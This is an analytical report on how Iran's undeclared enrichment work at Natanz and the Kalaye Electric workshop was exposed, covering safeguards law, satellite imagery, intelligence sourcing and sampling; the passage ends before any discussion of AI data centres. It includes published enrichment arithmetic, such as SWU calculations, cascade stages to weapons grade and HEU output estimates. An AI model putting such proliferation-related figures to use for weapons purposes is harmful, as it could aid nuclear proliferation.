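# How Iran's Undeclared Enrichment Plants at Natanz and Fordow Were Exposed, and What This Teaches About Finding Hidden AI Data Centres

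## Uranium enrichment and what Iran had to declare

Iran built uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and began both without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear material and facilities. An exiled opposition coalition, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), made Natanz public at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002 (Gerami and Goldschmidt, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, 2012). Iran confirmed the plant's existence to the IAEA the following February. Fordow became public in September 2009.

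Keeping the Natanz plant secret did not in itself break a rule, because Iran's deadline for reporting it depended on when uranium would first enter the building. This section therefore begins with what happens inside an enrichment plant.

### One plant, two uses

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split to release energy in most reactors. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry guide, gives 3 to 5 percent as the level most power reactors need and at least 90 percent as the level for weapons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary classifies uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at 20 percent or above as highly enriched (HEU). The agency treats HEU as material that could go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment.

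The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than one percent. The operator feeds uranium hexafluoride, a gas, into a thin cylinder spinning at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and a slow circulation along the cylinder carries the slightly richer gas to one end, where a pipe draws it off. Iran's first centrifuge, the IR-1, follows a Pakistani design called the P-1. Its rotor is 1.8 metres long and 10.5 centimetres across, and its wall moves at 350 metres a second, according to figures from an Iranian official reported in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008).

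A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. Connecting them in series raises the enrichment step by step, while adding more in parallel increases the amount of gas the cascade can process. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) estimates that 30 to 40 steps are enough to reach weapons level, even with first-generation centrifuges. The first complete cascade that Iran tested, in 2006, had 164 centrifuges.

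Analysts compare plants by the separative work unit (SWU), which measures the effort of separation. Despite the name it is not a unit of energy. The calculation assigns every batch of uranium a value per kilogram that depends only on its uranium-235 share x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Separative work is then the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what went in. With P kilograms of product, W of waste and F of feed:

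ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

V is zero for an even mixture and grows as the share of either isotope increases, so removing uranium-235 from the waste also counts as work. To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent, a plant that leaves 0.25 percent uranium-235 in the waste needs 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium. Lowering the waste to 0.20 percent raises the work to 8.9 SWU and reduces the feed to 9.4 kilograms. Glaser estimates that a P-1 centrifuge produces 2 to 3 SWU a year, so one machine would need about three years to make that kilogram.

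Iran told inspectors in February 2003 that the larger of its two plants at Natanz would hold more than 50,000 centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). At 2 to 3 SWU each, that is roughly 100,000 to 150,000 SWU a year. A typical large power reactor needs about 140,000, so the plant's size was consistent with Iran's stated purpose of fuelling power stations. It was also consistent with a weapons purpose, because a plant sized to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough HEU for dozens of weapons a year, as Wood and colleagues note.

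Most of the effort of enriching natural uranium to 90 percent goes into reaching the first 5 percent. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of reactor fuel, or about 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material, so by the time uranium reaches fuel grade, the plant has removed most of the unwanted mass and has little left to process. Wood and colleagues calculated that a plant of 5,904 P-1 centrifuges, starting from natural uranium, could make a little over 90 kilograms of HEU a year once its operators had rebuilt part of the pipework. By their estimate, a plant starting from LEU could make about as much with a third of the machines. The IAEA's planning figure for a first weapon is HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so either plant could make enough for about three weapons a year.

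Switching from LEU to HEU production does not take long either. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, and the operator can flush a stage in under an hour. Feeding LEU back through the same cascades would start to produce HEU within days. Repiping the cascades into a longer, narrower arrangement uses the machines more efficiently but could add weeks or months.

### Small, cool and nearly leak-free

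A reactor has to get rid of the heat it makes. The research reactor that Iran planned at Arak was rated at 40 megawatts of heat. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) uses as its test case a plant with 1,000 centrifuges of a later Pakistani type, the P-2, producing 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year. The plant would draw about 200 kilowatts, one two-hundredth of the Arak figure, and occupy around 500 square metres, or two tennis courts.

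Wood and colleagues give about 160 watts per square metre for a typical centrifuge plant, which is similar to a food services building and too little for infrared imaging to pick out. Habib's numbers work out to 400 watts per square metre. Both figures are small compared with the 10,000 watts per square metre of the older gaseous-diffusion plants, which used hundreds or thousands of large compressors to push uranium gas through barriers.

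Gas leaks are not much help either. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. Wood and colleagues judge the traces undetectable beyond a few kilometres. Habib estimated that the magnetic field from the motors of 1,000 unshielded centrifuges could be detected at a range of 0.5 to 3 kilometres, but an aluminium casing one centimetre thick cuts that to a few hundred metres at most. Methods like these could confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but their range is too short for searching a whole country.

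All of this applies to a small plant that its owner wants to hide. The underground halls at Natanz were much larger, and a commercial satellite could photograph their construction once somebody knew where to point it.

### A correct declaration and a complete one

Because remote sensing reveals so little about enrichment, the main check on it is legal. Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025). Under such an agreement, the state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors check the declaration by auditing the books, measuring the uranium, and installing seals and cameras.

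During routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed points in facilities and other places where nuclear material should be flowing, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. Routine inspections therefore don't cover a building that the state has not declared. The agency can ask for a special inspection when it finds the state's information inadequate, but Gerami and Goldschmidt point out that in practice inspectors still needed the Iranian authorities to let them into any suspected site.

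Safeguards specialists call a declaration correct if everything on it is as the state describes, and complete if nothing that belongs on it is missing. In September 2002, Iran's list had ten entries, at Tehran, Bushehr and Esfahan, one of them a decommissioned assembly. By June 2003 the IAEA had added five more, including the two plants at Natanz. Inspectors could have accounted for every gram of material at the original ten without learning anything about the other five.

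In principle, a comprehensive safeguards agreement has always covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. But IAEA inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared places, and the discovery of Iraq's covert weapons programme in 1991 showed the weakness of that approach. The IAEA began a programme in 1993 to strengthen its checks for completeness, and in 1995 its Board of Governors reaffirmed that safeguards should verify that declarations are both correct and complete, according to a timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021). Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors can test every figure in a declaration without learning what the state left out.

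### The deadline for reporting a new plant

Iran's safeguards agreement required it to supply design information on a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived. Design information describes the plant, its layout, and the form and flow of the uranium in it, and the IAEA uses it to plan inspections. The agreement left the exact deadline to Code 3.1 of a more detailed document, the Subsidiary Arrangements.

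From 1976 to 26 February 2003, the text in force for Iran set that deadline at 180 days before nuclear material entered the facility. A state could therefore build a plant and install the centrifuges before it had to declare them.

The IAEA's Board approved a stricter version in 1992. Revised Code 3.1 requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever is earlier, and to send further details as the design develops. Each state was bound only once it had accepted the change in an exchange of letters. Iran did not agree until the IAEA's visit in February 2003, and it confirmed this in a letter on 26 February. In 2007 it announced a return to the old text, and that announcement later became central to the argument over Fordow.

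It follows that in August 2002, building Natanz in silence did not by itself breach the reporting rule. This was no loophole that lawyers found afterwards. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that then went by ISIS, explained the six-month rule in December 2002, when it published satellite images of the site, and added that Iran had so far refused the newer one. (It described the newer rule as six months' notice before construction starts, which is slightly off, since what counts is the decision to build.)

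Iran told the IAEA that the smaller pilot plant at Natanz would begin single-machine tests in June 2003. If those tests were to use uranium, the old deadline for submitting design information fell around December 2002, four months after the NCRI's press conference. Iran declared the plant in February 2003 and sent preliminary design information in May. The IAEA did not treat this as a violation. Its June 2003 report lists five failures by Iran to meet its obligations, and the construction of Natanz is not among them. The failures involve roughly 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium that Iran imported in 1991 without reporting it, the work Iran did on that uranium, and the places that held the material and the waste.

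Iran's legal record on Natanz is better than the phrase "secret enrichment plant" suggests, and worse on matters that drew far less attention. The record does not establish what Iran intended, because a government that planned to declare the plant on time and one that planned never to declare it would have behaved the same way until the 180-day deadline. The NCRI revealed the plant before that deadline, so we cannot know what Iran would have done otherwise.

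In August 2002, Natanz was undeclared only in the everyday sense that Iran had not told the IAEA about it. The IAEA's glossary uses the term for a facility that the state already had a duty to report and did not, and Iran did not yet have that duty for Natanz. The other site the NCRI named was a plant at Arak for producing heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Heavy water plants are not nuclear facilities under a comprehensive agreement, so Iran had no duty under that agreement to declare the Arak plant at any stage.

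### The Additional Protocol and environmental sampling

Revised Code 3.1 requires an honest state to report a plant earlier, but it gives inspectors no new way to find one that a state has decided to conceal. The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol for that purpose, as a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it must supply information on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. The manufacturing information matters for enrichment because a workshop that makes centrifuge parts handles no uranium, so a state need not declare it under the basic agreement.

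The protocol also widens access. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting there. They can also take environmental samples outside declared locations by wiping surfaces for microscopic particles. The isotopes in a particle show how far its uranium was enriched, so dust can contradict an account of what a building was for, as particles from Iranian sites did in 2003. Under the basic agreement, inspectors may take such samples only where they already have access. Even under the protocol, they need the Board's approval to sample air, soil or water across a wide area in search of an unknown site.

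States can choose whether to accept an Additional Protocol. In 2023, 136 of the 181 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force also had one, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Iran had no Additional Protocol in 2002. In June 2003 the IAEA's Director General told the Board that without one the agency had only a limited ability to give credible assurances that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities, especially a state with a programme as extensive as Iran's. Iran signed a protocol on 18 December 2003, according to a timeline from the American broadcaster KTVZ. It followed the terms for a time without ratifying them, then applied them again under the 2015 nuclear deal.

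## Natanz, 2002: who found the plant and who made it public

US intelligence agencies probably found the Natanz site some months before the NCRI made it public, though much of the evidence for this comes from anonymous officials. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) was the first to identify it publicly as a likely centrifuge plant. Short accounts usually credit the NCRI with discovering the site. Paul Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel* quotes President George W. Bush telling reporters that Iran's sites came to light "because a dissident group pointed it out to the world".

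### From the first digging to the declaration

The start date comes from the NCRI itself. Its US representative, Alireza Jafarzadeh (2002), said in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* that two construction companies had begun work on the buildings two years earlier, so around 2000.

The main source for the American side is Mark Hibbs, a journalist who wrote for the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*. His article of 23 December 2002 was not online, so Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, copied out the key passages in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). Western officials told Hibbs that analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had spent about a year strengthening a suspicion that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The analysts worked partly from reconnaissance satellite images, supported by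 evidence of what Iran was trying to buy. The suspicion therefore dates back to roughly the end of 2001.

Hibbs's sources said that about six months before the article appeared, the IAEA received a limited part of the American findings, including the exact coordinates of Natanz and Arak. A few staff in Vienna then checked both places on commercial satellite photographs. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) reports that the agency had set up its own imagery unit only the year before.

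The NCRI held its press conference on 14 August 2002. The US government did not react officially at the time. In September, at the IAEA's General Conference, Iran's vice president and atomic energy chief, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, announced a plan for 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power within two decades. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, met him there and asked whether Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz, "as reported in the media in August 2002", as the IAEA later put it to its Board. Jafarzadeh's prepared remarks don't mention anything underground, so if ElBaradei did use that word in September, he may have got it from satellite images or from the Americans.

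Aghazadeh agreed to a visit. Iran set it for October, then postponed it to mid-December and again to February. In December, it attributed the delay to President Mohammad Khatami being abroad and officials needing time to prepare, according to the Associated Press (2002). Iran was within its rights to delay because, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, its agreements with the IAEA did not oblige it to allow visits to either site.

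On 12 December CNN broadcast the Institute's satellite images, and Natanz became a much bigger story. The next day the Iranian government's spokesman, Abdollah Ramezanzadeh, told reporters, "We don't have any hidden atomic activities" (Arab News, 2002). He also said that Natanz "is not under the ground", which the images contradicted.

ElBaradei finally arrived on 21 February 2003. During his two-day visit, Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz. The pilot plant was close to completion and would hold about 1,000 centrifuges. Workers had already installed more than 100 of the casings. The main plant was planned for over 50,000 centrifuges and was due to start receiving them in early 2005.

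How early the IAEA knew about the site is harder to settle. Four accounts give different dates:

- Gerami and Goldschmidt write that the US government "reportedly" briefed the agency nearly three months before the press conference, which would be in the second half of May 2002.
- Hibbs's unnamed sources put the handover of coordinates about six months before late December, so in June.
- ElBaradei, as the Associated Press reported in mid-December, said he had learned six months earlier that Iran was expanding its nuclear facilities. That is also June.
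- In CNN's *Interview with Mohamed ElBaradei* (2002), on 13 December, he said the agency had come to know about the two facilities in August and had then bought satellite images.

The difference between May and June is small and may come from loose counting. August is a real conflict, because the NCRI could then have been the IAEA's source. Lewis takes ElBaradei's "six months" as confirmation of Hibbs, but it is weaker evidence than that. The Associated Press reported that ElBaradei had learned of an expansion, but did not mention coordinates, Natanz or an American briefing. Neither does the agency's own summary of his press briefing, IAEA (2002). The summary quotes him as saying the recent reports "have not come as a surprise" and gives six months of discussions with Iran as the reason.

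The accounts can be reconciled. A few specialists may have had the coordinates in June while ElBaradei dated his knowledge of the sites from August, or he may have preferred not to discuss American intelligence on television. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, said on the record on 13 December that Washington had discussed both sites with the IAEA, but he did not say when (Boucher (2002), in *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program*). The claim that they talked before 14 August depends on Hibbs's anonymous sources and on later accounts that may well be repeating him.

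### What the NCRI knew about the site

Jafarzadeh's remarks were detailed, mostly about people and paperwork. He placed the site on the old Kashan–Natanz highway, across from a village called Deh-Zireh, 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan. He said Iran was building it under the cover of a project to fight desertification. He also said a front company called Kala-Electric handled the purchasing, and gave its street address in Tehran and its director's name. The company's workshop became the centre of the IAEA's investigation the following year. According to Jafarzadeh, the governor's office in Kashan was in a dispute with the Atomic Energy Organization, which would not tell it what the project was, and guards had turned away the province's deputy governor general. He said a former prime minister, Mir-Hossein Mousavi, had visited in early August. If that was right, some of the NCRI's information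 was less than two weeks old.

His text never uses the words "enrichment" or "centrifuge" about Natanz. NCRI officials described the site to the press as a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). An NCRI paper from December repeated that the site was for producing nuclear fuel and supplying reactors.

Lewis calls this a misidentification. Kerr says only that "fuel production" could imply something other than enrichment. Enrichment is one step in making fuel for most reactors, so the phrase was more vague than wrong. The Institute understood the NCRI to mean a fuel fabrication plant, which turns already enriched uranium into reactor fuel and does no enriching itself. On that reading, the NCRI had found a secret nuclear site but missed that it was for enrichment, which was why it mattered.

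The December paper, the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), was much better on the buildings. It described two halls of nearly 2.5 hectares each, eight metres underground, under 2.5 metres of concrete. Those areas are close to what analysts later measured. (The paper also put the fenced land at 100,000 hectares, almost certainly a mistake, since a square of that area would be more than 30 kilometres on a side.) But the August text had none of these details about the halls, and by December satellite pictures of the site were for sale. We therefore can't tell from the paper how much the NCRI knew about the halls when it held its press conference.

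The exiles' word alone was not a strong reason to believe the 2002 claim. In February 1992 the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), the organisation that leads the NCRI, had announced two "secret" nuclear sites, at Darkhouin and Gurgan. Both had been sites of French and Russian power reactor projects that had ended, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The 2002 claim was different because outsiders could check it with satellite imagery.

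### Boxes in a hole

The Institute started from a tip, the NCRI's description of the location, which gave a road, a village and a distance from a town. Its analysts searched the archive of Digital Globe, a commercial satellite company, and found a picture of the site taken on 16 September 2002, a month after the press conference. They later bought another from February 2003.

*The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) describes three large structures below ground level in the two images. Two were halls of about 190 by 170 metres, each roughly the area of four football pitches, and the third was a smaller support building between them. The walls were very thick, more than two metres according to press reports citing US government sources. A road ran down into the excavation. By February most of it was underground, and it ended in a tunnel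 entrance whose shape seemed to protect the plant from a direct bomb hit. Six large white-roofed buildings stood above ground nearby, inside a high-security enclosure, with no exhausts, roof exits or skylights over their main areas. The images also show cranes, cement production and heavy earth-moving trucks across the site.

In this method, called cut-and-cover, builders dig an open pit, put up the structure inside it, roof it and cover it with earth. *New Activities at the Esfahan and Natanz Nuclear Sites in Iran* (Brannan and Albright, 2006) gives a depth of almost 25 metres for the pit and a slightly smaller size for the halls, about 160 by 170 metres. Even at that size, area times depth comes to about 1.5 million cubic metres of earth, which the builders could not dig out and put somewhere discreetly. While the pit is open, anyone with pictures of it can count the halls, measure them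 and see how the roof is built.

The view does not last. Brannan and Albright set out four images in order:

- In September 2002, soil already covered the two halls, and trucks and steamrollers were laying a grey material on it, possibly cement. The support building was still open, with its posts visible.
- In February 2003, workers were placing what looked like concrete slabs on top of the grey layer.
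- In June 2003, earth was going over the slabs.
- In January 2006, earth covered everything, including the tunnels. The roofs of the halls were reportedly eight metres down.

(The figure of eight metres matches the NCRI's, but Brannan and Albright don't say who reported it, so it may not be independent.)

An analyst who first looked at Natanz in 2006 would have seen a fenced complex with roads and buildings, but could not have told from the picture that two halls of nearly three hectares each lay under the soil. The date of an image can therefore matter as much as its sharpness. Lewis remarks that the American coordinates reached Vienna at the best possible moment for buying incriminating photographs. A late tip can still work if a satellite happened to photograph the site while the pit was open and the satellite company kept the picture. The Institute benefited from such an archive.

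Satellite cameras were probably sharp enough for outsiders to spot the plant's construction. Pabian notes that France's SPOT-1 satellite was already taking pictures with 10-metre resolution in 1986. At that resolution, each hall would have been 16 to 19 pixels across, enough to show a very large rectangular excavation. But Iran covers more than 1.6 million square kilometres and has many large excavations unrelated to uranium.

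ISIS quickly suspected from the pictures that Natanz was a centrifuge plant, and in December it published a short explanation. It judged that a fuel fabrication plant was unlikely, that the site "possibly has a uranium enrichment plant", and that "the nature of the buildings" made a gas centrifuge plant the most likely type. Corey Hinderstein, an ISIS analyst, said much the same on CNN (2002). Lewis names her as the first person to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant.

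She was right, and her wording was suitably careful. But the Institute wrote that it had drawn on "other sources" as well as the image, and it credited "confidential sources" for part of its overall assessment. CNN reported in the same broadcast that US intelligence officials thought Natanz was an enrichment plant. We don't know how much the Institute would have concluded from the image alone, so this case doesn't prove that a good analyst can recognise a centrifuge plant from a photograph. Pabian's examples of mistaken identity include a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that was a cotton textile plant, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that suggested a reactor but was part of a hotel.

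Albright and Hinderstein gave a fuller argument in March 2003. They took the combined floor area of the halls as about 60,000 square metres, allowed roughly one square metre per centrifuge, and estimated that the halls would hold about 50,000 machines. At up to 5 SWU a year each, these would provide up to 250,000 SWU a year. Glaser's lower figure per machine would roughly halve that total. The method is reasonable and shows how much can be learned from a floor plan. However, Iran had told the IAEA three weeks earlier that the plant would hold over 50,000 centrifuges, so the estimate was not a blind test.

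Albright and Hinderstein thought the plant's size supported Iran's statement that it wanted reactor fuel, although the plant was too small to fuel all the reactors Iran planned. Those reactors, totalling 6,000 megawatts, would have needed about 600,000 SWU a year. They reckoned that 10,000 SWU, 4 percent of their estimate for the plant, would be enough for three weapons a year, and that Iran could get it from a small part of the plant or from another, much smaller one.

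Boucher interpreted the burial differently, saying on 13 December that Iran had "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility" and had probably never meant to declare it. Albright and Hinderstein thought the most likely reason for building underground was to survive an air attack. A government that expected to be bombed would bury a plant whether or not it meant to declare it, so the burial is weak evidence about whether Iran planned to tell the IAEA.

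The pictures could not show how far Iran had got with the centrifuges. Before the February visit, one official told Hibbs that it would be "a number of years at least" before an enrichment plant could run at Natanz. Another worried that the buildings might be empty and that ElBaradei would have nothing to say when he came out. The enormous pits had attracted all the attention, but ElBaradei's party found the centrifuges in a fairly ordinary white-roofed building above ground. About 160 were connected in a cascade, with no uranium in them, and there were parts for another 1,000. In Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006), Kerr recalls a State Department official telling him afterwards that the IAEA's people were "taken aback".

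### What US intelligence knew, and how

George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, made the strongest public claim that the United States already knew. In his speech *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Tenet, 2004), given at Georgetown University on 5 February 2004, he said it was "flat wrong" that reports from the Iranian opposition had surprised his agencies. He gave no details, saying that he could not.

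Tenet's claim deserves some weight because he was in a position to know and made it on the record. But he was defending his agencies after they had failed to find the weapons they expected in Iraq, so he had good reason to list successes. He also spoke of opposition reports "last year", which in February 2004 meant 2003, whereas the Natanz press conference was in August 2002. Taken literally, his remark does not refer to Natanz, though he was probably speaking loosely.

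Two less well-supported statements also suggest that intelligence agencies knew before the NCRI went public. Anonymous intelligence sources told *Newsweek*, in a report that Kerr discusses, that US agencies had given policymakers the same information in classified form "well before" the NCRI's announcement. In the Washington Institute's *The Iranian Nuclear Threat and U.S. Policy (Part I)* (2003), a speaker from the Institute said that intelligence agencies had known of some of the secret sites long before August 2002, but he did not say how he knew.

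"Here we suddenly discover that Iran is much further along", Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, said on CNN in March 2003, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Making Nuclear Advances, U.S. Says* reported. This need not contradict Tenet, because Powell was talking about Iran's progress and Tenet about whether the opposition's reports were news. The United States could have known for a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz without knowing that 160 centrifuges were already standing in the pilot plant. Kerr suggests something similar, and adds that US officials may have known more about Iran's progress than they told the IAEA in Vienna.

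The American case also drew on procurement information. A satellite image can show a large hole without showing what will go into it. Records of centrifuge parts purchases suggest what a country is building, but usually not where. Images "supported by procurement information", as Hibbs describes them, are therefore more convincing than either kind of evidence alone.

In early 2003 Iran told the IAEA that its research and design work had begun about five years earlier and had relied heavily on modelling and simulation. By September, according to the Institute's speaker, it said the programme dated from 1985. It had bought a complete set of centrifuge drawings through an intermediary in 1987, then components, in some cases by the thousand. The speaker said the purchases were ultimately traced to Pakistan.

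A. Q. Khan was at the centre of that trade. He had led Pakistan's enrichment programme and sold centrifuge technology abroad through a private network of agents, front companies and workshops. Tenet said in the same speech that American spies had penetrated the network "through a series of daring operations over several years", and that it had offered its goods to Iran. In his 2006 post on Arms Control Wonk, Lewis cites Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*. According to Suskind, US intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers.

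Lewis calls this "the last piece of the puzzle", and it makes the rest more plausible. An agency with a source among Iran's suppliers would have had good reason to suspect centrifuges when large holes appeared near Natanz. It also fits with the government's regular reports to Congress before August 2002, in which it warned that Iran was using its civilian programme to justify acquiring fuel-cycle technology. The penetration is on the record, but its connection with Natanz is Lewis's inference. Tenet never said that the penetration led anyone to the plant, and Lewis does not cite Suskind as saying so.

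US agencies had probably identified Natanz as a suspected enrichment site before the NCRI named it. Hibbs published his account within months, it includes specific details that his sources had little reason to invent, and Tenet and Powell later made on-the-record statements consistent with it. No dated document has been declassified, so the exact months of the discovery and of the briefing to the IAEA remain uncertain.

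### Where the NCRI got its information

If the Americans knew first, the NCRI may have learned about Natanz from them. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, stresses that the briefing in Vienna came a few weeks before the press conference. In his earlier post he went further and said that somebody leaked the American findings to the NCRI, which repeated them and got the details wrong. He introduces this account with "As I understand the sequence of events" and names no leaker or witness.

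The timing suggests a leak, and a second-hand source would explain why the NCRI was so vague about what the plant was for. But the Americans reportedly had exact coordinates and had judged that Natanz was an enrichment plant, and Jafarzadeh gave his audience neither the coordinates nor that judgment. He described a village, a highway, an office address and a quarrel with the governor of Kashan. Somebody leaking a satellite finding would not normally include the quarrel. The leaker may have held back the technical part, or the NCRI may have added local details to a leak, but both explanations need an extra assumption.

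The NCRI attributes its information to people it had in Iran. Jafarzadeh credited the MEK's command inside the country, and Al Bawaba reported that the group cited sources within the Iranian government. A senior Iranian official said something similar, which makes the claim harder to dismiss as self-promotion. Hassan Rowhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator and later its president, discussed the exposure of Natanz in a speech to an Iranian government council on 1 November 2004 (Rowhani (2004), in *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and the IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*). In the passage that Kerr quotes, Rowhani said that MEK members had come and gone in the area, taken pictures and gathered information by telephone. He also said that one or two employees of Iran's atomic energy agency were spies for other countries and had photographed the digging, and that the West had used satellites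 too.

Rowhani may have had an incomplete picture, and blaming spies is convenient for a government that has lost a secret. But he gave the exiles part of the credit when he could have given it all to foreign agencies, and he had no wish to flatter the MEK, which he called *monafeqin* (hypocrites), the usual official insult. He also mentioned a different cover story, a wheat silo, so he doesn't seem to have been repeating the NCRI's version.

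The remaining account is that Israeli intelligence passed the evidence to the MEK. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* says "it is widely believed" that this happened, but names nobody who believes it. The Institute's speaker said in 2003 that the US and Israeli governments had been "surprisingly quiet" about sites that intelligence agencies already knew about. That would suggest Israel had something to pass on, but it isn't evidence that Israel did so. An intelligence service might well prefer to publish through exiles to hide its own sources, and a real handover would leave few traces for the same reason. The Israeli account could be true, but it has the least support.

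More than one of these explanations may be true. A foreign intelligence service could have told the MEK roughly where to look, and MEK members could then have driven to Deh-Zireh and asked around. Given the local detail, at least some of the information probably came from people in Iran, whoever prompted them.

Wherever the NCRI got its information, its press conference gave the IAEA something it could use openly. The agency reportedly had coordinates by June, but it needed Iran's permission to visit, and quoting one government's secret intelligence to another is awkward. In September ElBaradei could ask Aghazadeh about a story from the newspapers. He may have raised the matter earlier, since he spoke in December of six months of discussions with Iran, but the earliest question about Natanz in the agency's report to its Board is the one he asked a month after the NCRI's announcement.

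## Kalaye Electric, 2003: testing Iran's claim that no uranium had been used

During the February 2003 visit at which Iran declared the Natanz plants, IAEA officials also asked about a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company. Six months earlier, Jafarzadeh had named the company, which he called Kala-Electric, as a front for purchasing. The IAEA says only that it raised "information in open sources" about possible enrichment at the workshop. That claim goes further than Jafarzadeh's, so the agency may also have been referring to a later report.

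Iran said that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but that nobody had used nuclear material in developing the centrifuges, there or anywhere else in the country. It said the work had started in 1997 and drew on published literature, without foreign help, and that all the testing had relied on simulation or on running machines in a vacuum. By the end of October, Iran had retracted nearly all of these claims.

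Iran had no duty to declare a workshop that only made parts. But if anyone had separated uranium isotopes there, even on a small scale, the workshop was an enrichment plant under Iran's safeguards agreement, and Iran should have reported it.

### Why the experts did not believe it

A team of IAEA centrifuge specialists went to Iran from 7 to 11 June. They asked where Iran had got two numbers in its calculations: how much a single centrifuge enriches uranium, and how much separative work it does. Engineers normally get these by running uranium hexafluoride (UF6) through a centrifuge and measuring what comes out. Iranian officials said they had taken them from an original centrifuge "sketch" and worked out the rest from open literature.

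The specialists concluded that the machines at Natanz were recognisably an early European design, and that Iran could not have developed them to that level from open sources and computer simulation alone, without testing with UF6. The IAEA published these conclusions in August. A State Department official called Iran's account "extremely implausible" and said there was no precedent for it (Kerr (2003), in *IAEA Presses Iran to Comply With Nuclear Safeguards*).

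This was an inference from how other countries had developed centrifuges, and Iran could partly answer it, because a country with a proven foreign design has less to find out for itself. In August Iran admitted that the work had started in 1985 and that it had foreign drawings and components, but it still denied using uranium. It now said that it had not even run an inert gas through the machines, although according to the agency's June report, Iran had described rotor tests "both with and without inert gas".

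### Nearly six months to get a sample

The IAEA had asked in February to visit the workshop and take environmental samples. Iran refused, saying that both were obligatory only under an Additional Protocol, which it did not have. This was a respectable legal position, and the IAEA based its request on Iran's own "stated policy of transparency". But Iran's argument depended on the workshop never having held uranium, which the IAEA wanted to check by taking samples.

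In March Iran let inspectors into part of the premises. It kept one building closed, and officials said it was used for storage and no keys were available, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report. In May inspectors saw the whole workshop but could not take samples. Kerr reported that on 20 June Aghazadeh suggested on Iranian television that Iran would not allow sampling there at all. Iran refused sampling again in July, saying it wanted to propose a comprehensive solution to all the enrichment questions. It agreed later that month, and inspectors took samples during a visit from 9 to 12 August.

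Inspectors noted considerable modifications to the site since March. Iran said these were to convert a storage building into a laboratory for non-destructive analysis. The IAEA warned at the time that the work might affect its samples. In November 2004 it listed the renovation among Iran's steps to conceal the programme and said the work was meant to prevent detection of the use of nuclear material.

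The centrifuges were gone too. In early October 2003 Iran told inspectors that it had scrapped them, but it had stored them at Pars Trash, a related company in Tehran, and it showed them to inspectors at Natanz on 30 and 31 October. Iran first said that it had dismantled the test facility at the end of 2002, but a later IAEA report gives the date as spring 2003. If the later date is right, some of the equipment may still have been on the premises when officials could not find the keys.

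The building work did not remove all traces of uranium. On 16 September the IAEA told Iran that the August samples contained particles of both HEU and LEU, and that neither matched the nuclear material Iran had declared.

### The cylinders that weighed too little

Bookkeeping provided a separate line of evidence. The unreported uranium Iran imported in 1991 included about a tonne of natural UF6, in one large cylinder and two small ones. A State Department official told Kerr that China had supplied the uranium. Iran said it had not processed any of the gas, and specifically had not used it in centrifuge tests.

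Inspectors checked the cylinders in March and found that one of the small ones was lighter than declared. Iran said 1.9 kilograms had escaped from the two small cylinders through leaking valves. In April it added that staff had noticed the leaks only a year earlier. By August Iran was also citing evaporation, since the cylinders had stood in a room under the roof of the Tehran Research Reactor building, where the temperature reached 55°C in summer.

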